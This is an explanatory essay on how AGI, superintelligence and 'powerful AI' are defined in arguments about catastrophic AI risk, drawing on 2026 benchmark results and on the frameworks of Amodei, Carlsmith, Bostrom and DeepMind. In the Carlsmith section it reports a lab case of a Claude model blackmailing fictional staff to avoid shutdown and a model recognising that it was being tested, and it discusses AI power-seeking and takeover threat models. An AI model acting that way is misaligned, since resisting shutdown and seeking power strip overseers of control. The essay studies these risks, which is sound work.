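# How "Powerful AI" Is Defined in Debates About Risk, and Whether Such Systems Exist

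## Why arguments about AI risk need a definition

Powerful AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and transformative AI are names for AI systems above some level of ability. AGI usually means roughly human ability across a wide range of mental tasks, though authors differ on which humans and which tasks. Superintelligence means ability far beyond the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run in millions of copies. Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern systems of these kinds, so whether the arguments apply to the systems of late 2026 depends on how these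 terms are defined and whether those systems meet the definitions.

### One set of results, two verdicts

People can agree on an AI system's test scores and still disagree about whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. One of the tests it took was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of abstract turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It pointed out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

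The consultancy Forrester drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In August 2025 it had described AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to come in four stages, starting with "competent" AGI, which is effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester judged that Astra has reached this first stage because it builds tools that nobody specified, learns within a session (but forgets afterwards), and can clarify a goal in conversation, though unreliably.

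So the dispute is over what "AGI" means. Forrester's first stage includes systems that work in only one domain and under human supervision, which seem odd to call general. Still, Forrester set its criteria thirteen months in advance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both announced that month that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

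### Model, system, harness

Explaining the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% requires a few terms. A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. By itself, it keeps no memory between requests. A system is the model plus the tools, memory and software around it. If that software lets the model take a series of actions towards a goal without someone prompting each step, the system is an agent. The software around a model during a test is the harness, which determines what the model can see, do and remember.

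ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups, using the same network in both. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compressed the older parts of long conversations. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

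Arguments about risk usually need to consider the whole system, not just the model, because the whole system is what people will run. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports the gap between the two scores, but its title goes too far. No harness solves a game without a model, and the lower score, 62.7%, also came from a harness. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, gives a better reading, which is that both scores are real, but the lower one is closer to a measurement of the model and the higher one measures a tuned system. The adapter is hardly a cheat, since people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize nonetheless expects a future AGI to manage in the Standard harness.

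Forrester credits Astra with writing Python libraries in mid-game in the same sentence as the 62.7% score, but the libraries came from a differently equipped system than the score did. ARC Prize saw them in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. In one maze game with guards, for example, Astra wrote a maze solver and then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. The people who had tested the games had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

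The same mistake can happen between models. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several systems.

### What an undefined claim leaves open

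People can argue indefinitely about whether "powerful AI could cause a catastrophe" if nobody has defined "powerful AI" beforehand. If a system as strong as Astra runs for two years and nothing terrible happens, a critic will count that against the claim, but a defender can reply that the system was never powerful AI. If the system does take part in a disaster, the critic can say that this was ordinary misuse of ordinary software.

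A claim about AI risk becomes testable when it takes the form "systems that can do X, under conditions Y, would make a catastrophe likely by route Z." Anyone can then check whether a given system does X. Whether X is enough for Z is a separate question, and people who disagree about risk often disagree about only one of the two. A definition fixes which systems the evidence is about, but "likely" is still a statement of probability. A year without a catastrophe does not refute it, just as one safe drive does not refute the danger of driving drunk.

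In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts the discussion of risk by being precise about the level of AI involved, then turns to dangers ranging from AI systems with hostile goals to mass unemployment. These dangers may not all require the same level of AI. Mass unemployment would require systems that are cheaper than workers across many jobs, while a crippling cyberattack would require only one skill, perhaps used once.

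Claims about AI risk need a definition even if AI progress is gradual. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Astra's release. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that he sees no significance in declaring that AGI has arrived, and that he says his colleagues talk of a continuous ramp instead. He is probably right that no single day will divide the world before AGI from the world after it, but anyone who thinks the upper part of the ramp is dangerous still has to say roughly where that part begins.

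### The parts of a definition

When Information Age asked Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", she listed roughly what a definition should specify: which humans, smarter at what, in which environments, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

The first question is what a system must be good at, because a definition has to count something as achievement. Test scores are the simplest choice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and covers ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, both older OpenAI models. OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As 吴 notes, this description does not require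 consciousness or humanlike thought. Johnson objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a change in licensing law could make a system qualify as AGI without any change to the system itself. OpenAI's announcement also did not settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition. The company has a benchmark of paid professional tasks, GDPval, but published no Astra result on it, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out.

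ARC Prize judges intelligence by speed of learning, on the view that a system that needs a million examples of a task has shown less intelligence than a person who learns it in ten minutes. Definitions of transformative AI are based on effects on the world. These definitions are the hardest to dispute once the effects have happened, but they are the least useful before then because nobody can observe the effects yet.

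Definitions also differ in whom they compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, and Amodei uses a Nobel Prize winner. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. This excludes people who failed the level, so the bar is somewhat higher than "the typical person". With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

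The breadth of a definition often depends on one word, such as "any" or "most". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. One such gap would keep Astra from meeting a definition that contains "any skill", but would barely matter under one that contains "most work". A paraphrase can also change the requirements without anyone noticing. Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI's old definition as a system that does *all* economically valuable work *as well as or better than* humans, which is stricter than the Charter on breadth and more lenient on skill.

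The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* show why a definition matters. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to routine office work. These percentages do not share a scale, and 41.4% is not a percentage of a human office worker's performance. 吴 interprets the results to mean that Astra excels at tasks with clear rules and answers a machine can check, but often fails at long tasks with vague goals. That seems plausible, although the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

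Autonomy is the amount of work a system does before a person has to step in. OpenAI's Charter refers to "highly autonomous" systems, while Forrester's first stage involves "close supervision", which is nearly the opposite. Scale is how many copies can run at once, and how fast. Tests of a single copy don't measure scale, but some arguments about catastrophe depend heavily on it.

Finally, a definition needs to state its conditions on tools, cost and reliability. The harness results above show the effect that tools and memory can have, and reliability can matter as much. According to 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. Saying that Astra "works alone for half a day" leaves out the half of attempts that fail. ARC Prize paid its human testers about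 $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also calculated that electricity equivalent to the energy a human brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents. Astra uses fewer actions than people but far more energy, so whether it works "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource is measured.

### Where the words came from

The term AGI first appeared in an argument about catastrophe, the physicist Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that fully automated military production would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable, because each side would feel pressure to build up first. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any phase of industrial or military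 operations. It did not matter to him whether they were conscious. He also wrote that people tire, go home and resist orders, whereas machines and their software can multiply without a 20-year education, up to the limits of manufacturing.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's early use of the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, at a time when "AI" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters. According to 虎嗅, they rejected "Real AI" and by 2002 had settled on "artificial general intelligence", a suggestion from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Around 2005 Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the term first. In Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, Legg remembers the reaction as "Who are you?" IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits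 the researcher Ben Goertzel with making the term popular in 2007.

With the second coinage, Legg, Goertzel and their colleagues wanted instead to set their ambition apart from narrow programs by its generality. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined superintelligence, which lies beyond that point, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

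In 2023 governments took up another term, "frontier AI". The declaration they signed that November at Bletchley Park in England, at the first international summit on AI safety, used it to mean mainly highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition is relative, so a frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, even though it is as capable as it was then. The definition suits a regulator who wants to monitor the newest models, but it doesn't help specify the level of ability at which the danger starts.

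Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He disliked "AGI" because he found it imprecise, full of hype and, as Huxiu (虎嗅) also reports, too close to science fiction. The essay was about AI's benefits, but he later used the same definition in his essay on its risks.

### General, expert, dangerous

Three questions tend to get tangled in all this. Is the system general? Is it expert? Is it dangerous?

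Generality and skill can vary independently. Pocket calculators, as Musser puts it, are superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google looks only at generality, which is why he and Peter Norvig could announce in 2023 that AGI had arrived. He complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the early AGI community, denies that today's systems are even general, because they have to read the entire internet to learn what they know. The two could watch the same system perform the same task and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of things it can do and Bach cares about how it came to do them.

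Whether a system is dangerous is also a separate question from whether it is AGI. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to get that rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The same model got 41.4% on AutomationBench. A system can be dangerous without being good at other kinds of work, so falling short of AGI does not make Astra harmless. Generality does not make a system dangerous either, since the language models of 2023 were general in Agüera y Arcas's sense but could not carry out attacks like these.

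How dangerous a system is also depends on who can use it and with what safeguards. OpenAI reports that when experts tested Astra with its production safeguards off, it could exploit unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened browsers. The public version refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. Measured capability also depends on the benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected that result, so it built a second version of the benchmark using flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%.

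## Definitions written for arguments about catastrophe

Amodei, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, Nick Bostrom, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have all defined kinds of AI system that matter to arguments about catastrophe. Their definitions differ, largely because the authors have in mind different ways a catastrophe could happen. One way to judge such a definition is to ask which step of the argument would fail if a system lacked one of the properties it lists.

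### Amodei's six properties and five risks

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave powerful AI six properties:

1. Expert skill: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
2. Interfaces: it can do anything a person working remotely can do, including using the internet, ordering materials and giving people directions.
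3. Autonomy: it can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
4. Physical reach: it has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Copies and speed: the computers that trained it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. Cooperation: the copies can work on separate tasks or join forces, as human colleagues do.

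He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but the full list is stricter. The second property requires the system to do remote work better than the most capable humans in the world, so a system that was brilliant at biology but bad at using a mouse and keyboard would not qualify.

The list does not cover the system's goals, which Amodei addresses through a thought experiment in his essay on the risks. A national security adviser learns that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, has appeared somewhere in the world. Amodei thinks the adviser should worry about five things: the country might turn on everyone else ("autonomy risks", or loss of control), terrorists might use it for destruction, a dictator or company might use it to seize power, its peaceful work might wreck the job market, and the pace of change might have destabilising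 indirect effects.

These risks depend on different properties. Amodei traces loss of control to a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability. His list of six properties includes intelligence and agency. It also includes the ability to work alone for weeks, which at least partly provides coherence, the steady pursuit of an aim. Poor controllability is not on the list because it depends on how well developers can train and steer the system. If developers could steer it reliably, a system with all six properties would not pose this risk, though it could still pose the other four.

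Misuse for destruction depends on an AI system supplying expert skill that the user lacks. Amodei observes that people who are able to release a plague rarely want to, since they probably have a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI system that coached a disturbed loner through the work over weeks or months would give that ability to someone who wants to use it.

Seizing power depends more on how many AI copies there are and whether they obey. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Millions of obedient AI copies could control drones, read everyone's messages and tailor propaganda to each citizen. It also matters how far ahead a state's AI is, because the state gains less over rivals with comparable AI, although it could still repress its own population.

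Breadth is the important property for the job market. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, but an AI system with most human cognitive abilities would also be good at the new jobs. The indirect effects range from radical changes to human biology to people becoming addicted to AI companions, so no single property explains them all.

Amodei thinks intelligence cannot overcome every obstacle. Cells grow at a fixed speed, data may be missing, and chaotic systems stay unpredictable. He also counts laws and ethical limits as obstacles, but these only hold back a system that respects them. A hostile system could skip clinical trials, for example, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

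### Carlsmith's planners

Carlsmith's definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires less breadth of skill than Amodei's but adds conditions on how the system reasons. He calls the systems that meet it APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make plans for achieving objectives, and it carries them out. The model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power.

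Carlsmith applies the planning condition loosely. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, counts as a planner, while a thermostat does not. A system that writes a business plan on request does not count either, unless it also plans its own outputs to achieve some objective. He considers a system strategically aware if it could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo does not qualify because it models only the Go board.

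Carlsmith's argument has six steps. By 2070, APS systems become possible and affordable, and people have strong incentives to build them. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps are true at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

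Planning and strategic awareness matter most when systems start to seek power. Power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with a flawed objective has a reason to seek it, and strategic awareness lets the planner recognise that reason. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but it is not power-seeking unless the system also, for example, hacks into more computers or resists when people try to take back the grid. Advanced capability matters later, when people fight back and the system has to beat them.

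Carlsmith suspects that the step from planning to power-seeking is one of the places where his own concepts might mislead, because people make plans and understand power, yet most don't try to rule the world. He replies that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. Amodei is more sceptical. He thinks the usual argument wrongly assumes that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He still worries about stranger failures, such as a model that concludes it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Such a model could attack people without first calculating that power is useful, though it would probably need strategic awareness to succeed.

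When Carlsmith wrote, he believed that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses his condition of strategic awareness alongside a kind of awareness that is easier to check, which is whether a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. By January 2026 there was some evidence of both kinds. Amodei reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in some pre-release tests that it was being tested. In a laboratory experiment, a Claude model that expected to be shut down sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Neither result shows advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, but together they make it hard to maintain that AI systems have no strategic awareness at all.

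### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition is much more demanding. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as human thinking is beyond other animals. The guide compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes, respectively.

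Amodei's powerful AI is closest to the speed and collective forms, since it has millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His definition also requires it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, but Nobel Prize winners are human, so this does not require the quality form. Having millions of copies may not be enough for the collective form. A glossary entry based on Bostrom's book on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires the group to far outperform any current cognitive system "across many very general domains", so a million copies that could only hack would not qualify. One commenter on the reading guide doubts that more minds bring proportionally more genius, since the world has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts. Another replies that, in science, earlier researchers had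 already made the easy discoveries.

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe starts from the idea that intelligence brings power. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, attributes humanity's dominance to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. Bostrom also argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. Superhuman ability matters for the claim about power, and the phrase "virtually all domains" matters because it leaves people almost no field in which they could outwit the system. The argument may need only one of the three forms at the start, because Bostrom thinks that each could eventually produce the others. A very fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one.

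Carlsmith finds the comparison with other species suggestive but incomplete. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, and human power also comes from accumulated culture and technology. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's book uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measured on a single scale. The difference matters for a system that does some tasks much better than others, because it has no obvious place on a single scale even if we can list the tasks it does well.

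### Terms for particular dangers

*A Definition of AGI*, the paper that scores AI systems on ten areas of cognition, also defines several "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that it expects could arrive before or after AGI. Besides Bostrom's superintelligence, there are five:

- Pandemic AI can "engineer and produce new, infectious, and virulent pathogens" that could cause a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can "design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage cyber campaigns" against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids.
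- Self-Sustaining AI can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence".
- Recursive AI can do all the work of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better AI systems.
- Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete.

Each term fits one part of an argument about risk. Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are relevant to misuse, Self-Sustaining AI to loss of control, and Replacement AI to mass unemployment. Recursive AI is a possible route to superintelligence. None of the five definitions requires the system to be good at anything unrelated to the danger.

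Even these narrow definitions can leave out the dangers they were written to cover. A system could help someone start a pandemic without being Pandemic AI, because a chatbot that coaches someone through making a pathogen does not "produce" it, and a known virus is not "new". Yet coaching is the case that worries Amodei most, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. The definition of Self-Sustaining AI may instead be too broad, since a program that paid for its own servers through petty fraud and moved whenever someone found it might qualify without threatening any government. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is close to the definition of Cyberwarfare AI, but breaking into well-protected systems is only part of a campaign against a power grid.

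### Removing one property at a time

We can also test what each property contributes by removing it from Amodei's list, keeping the rest, and checking which of his five risks remain. Amodei does not do this himself, so the conclusions below are inferences from his account of each risk and from Carlsmith's account of power-seeking. Amodei's list covers breadth in the phrase "most relevant fields" rather than as a separate item.

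| Property removed | Loss of control | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power | Economic disruption | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Mostly goes | Mostly stays | Partly stays | Much weaker | Partly stay |
| Breadth | Mostly goes | Stays | Partly stays | Much weaker | Partly stay |
| Copies and speed | Mostly goes | Stays, but less likely | Mostly goes | Goes | Mostly go |
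| Expert skill | Weaker | Mostly goes | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Partly stay |

Without autonomy, the system is an expert in every field that only answers questions. It can still coach someone through making a biological weapon, because the person does the laboratory work. It can also advise a dictator on strategy, as what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", but the dictator still needs people to carry out the plans. Fewer jobs disappear because people still have to do the work that answering questions doesn't cover. Amodei points out that if a machine makes widgets and leaves workers 1% of the effort, they can make 100 times as many.

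Limiting a system to answering questions removes most of the risk of losing control of it, because the system then has few ways to act. Some risk remains, since Carlsmith allows that such a system may still be a planner, and a planner could choose its answers to steer the people who rely on them. The restriction is also hard to maintain, because anyone who can connect the model to a suitable harness can turn its answers into actions.

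Without breadth, a system could be a superb virologist that can do nothing else. The danger of a biological attack would be unchanged, but the shock to employment would be of a kind that economies have absorbed before. If AI took over entry-level work in finance alone, workers could move to consulting or law. The risk of losing control depends on which skill remains. A narrow virologist would probably not understand its own situation well enough to seek power, but a superb hacker that knew a lot about the world might. Carlsmith's definition covers such a hacker because it requires superhuman skill at only some tasks.

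A single copy of the system running at human speed is about as dangerous as one human genius. It could help one group build a weapon, but Amodei fears a major attack because millions of people would have access over several years. It could not monitor a population or noticeably affect the job market. To take over, it would probably have to copy itself first, so the danger stays limited only as long as people control the computers it would need.

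A system with only average human skill, but the same autonomy, breadth, speed and millions of copies, could still cause most of the economic disruption, since most jobs do not require a Nobel Prize winner and Amodei's own warning was about entry-level office work. Much of the danger of repression would also remain, because reading messages takes obedience and patience more than genius. Most of the biological danger would disappear, because a loner seeking a weapon would have an assistant that knows no more than he does. But that danger would return well below Amodei's bar of a Nobel Prize winner, because the expertise he fears is that of a virologist with a doctorate. It is unclear whether the system could still take over. Millions of fast workers might achieve together what none could alone, but Carlsmith would require them to outperform the best humans at something.

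The argument about loss of control is clearly weaker if the system lacks any one of the properties. The same is true of the arguments about indirect effects, though these effects are too varied to judge as a group. For misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power and economic disruption, the system could lack at least one property in each case without weakening the argument much.

### Whether the bar is too high

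One objection to Amodei's definition is that a narrow or unreliable system could do great harm long before any system has all six properties. Amodei himself supplies some evidence for this from a time when, by his account, powerful AI did not yet exist. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them large and some for state-sponsored espionage.

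These findings should not be overstated, since doubling a very small chance leaves it small, and people who could use such help may not want to. Still, Anthropic took them seriously enough to spend close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models on filters against biological weapons. Unreliability is also limited protection when attackers can easily try again. An attacker who fails to break into nine companies can still succeed with the tenth. Unreliability protects better against biological attacks, where a failed attempt can waste months of work.

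The definition is more misleading if the abilities arrive at different times. Amodei expects that uneven profiles may not matter in the end, because AI is improving fairly uniformly. *A Definition of AGI* found a very uneven profile in 2025, with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. If profiles stay this uneven, several dangers will appear before any system has all six properties, so "powerful AI" is too high a threshold for judging the risk of misuse.

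The case for requiring several properties at once is much stronger for takeover. Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek power can only do harm with the power it already has, and will not resist attempts to stop it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. To disempower humanity permanently, an AI system has to keep winning after people notice and start to respond. That probably takes planning, strategic awareness, expert skill and large numbers together.

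This reply works for takeover but not for every catastrophe of the same size. Amodei discusses "mirror life", organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break down such organisms, which in the worst case could spread and destroy all life on Earth. An AI system that helped someone create them would need extraordinary skill in biology, well beyond that of early 2026 models, but it would not need to want power or have much skill at anything else.

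Amodei's list does not quite fit even the risk of takeover. It includes writing extremely good novels, which a takeover would hardly require, and leaves out whether people can control the system. Carlsmith deliberately set his own bar low enough to include some systems that may not be very threatening, and he doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the danger. He also points out that the properties need not belong to a single model. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict earnings, a third to judge whether the plans are legal and a fourth to assign the work. The combination would be a strategic planner even though none of its parts is. Tests for APS systems therefore have to cover connected systems, because testing each model alone could miss the danger.

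## Expert-level skill, and which humans to compare with

Suppose an AI system translates Finnish about as well as a second-year student of the language. Most people know no Finnish, so the system translates it better than the average adult, and better than the average well-educated adult. It translates worse than every professional translator. Whether the system counts as skilled therefore depends only on which group it is compared with.

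In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tests this claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim holds only if AGI means good performance on tasks. It fails if AGI means reaching a set level across most tasks, having a humanlike mental profile, or learning new skills efficiently. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another scorer might rate some of them differently.

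Some standards are also higher than they sound. Half of all translators are at least as good as the median translator, but no one person matches the median translator, radiologist and tax lawyer at once. A system that matched the median professional in every field would have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had, even if it wasn't the best at anything. Amodei requires both range and depth, since a system must exceed a Nobel Prize winner's ability in most fields, and no prize winner has that much ability in so many fields. The highest standard is all experts combined, which a system meets only by beating the best person at each task.

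### Google DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI", a framework from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*), includes the comparison group in its definition. It rates AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy has a separate scale.

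| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
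| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess program Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level of general ability, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They rated the models only Emerging at most other tasks,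 including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging AGI overall.

Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and that OpenAI's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI. They expect many of the concerns about existential risk to arise at levels 4 and 5. Below level 3, they think the risks come more from what people do with AI.

Morris and colleagues do not provide a test for their framework. They do not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, except that it will probably be very high and less than 100%. The placements in the table are therefore their own estimates, and at least one does not strictly follow their rules. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw, but their rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. It might have been rated lower if they had compared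 it with professional illustrators.

They revised the paper in September 2025, renaming level 4 (formerly "Virtuoso") but leaving the 2023 placements unchanged. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, proposes a way to measure AI systems against people. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, in ten areas such as memory, attention and social cognition, then calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each area. The paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems and does not rate any real ones.

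Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, which matters a lot for rare skills. Suppose one such adult in a thousand can do research mathematics. A system worse than all of those people could still outperform 99.9% of the sample, but it would not even be Competent by the 2023 rule. The problem is smaller for abilities everyone has, such as attention and memory, which are mainly what they want to measure. They also say that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten areas would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

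They found few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition or a system's knowledge of its own thinking. 吴 reports that DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in five poorly covered areas. Until such tests exist, the evidence about expert skill comes from exams, comparisons of finished work and new research results.

### Exam questions

Exams are the easiest way to measure expertise. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists human scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which puts it ahead of the experts at answering exam questions. Every other model in OpenAI's comparison also beats the experts, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%,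 so the test is no longer useful for comparing strong models with each other.

Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to comparing AI systems with all experts combined. It has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. No specialist could be expected to know more than a small part of it, so there is no obvious human score to beat. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

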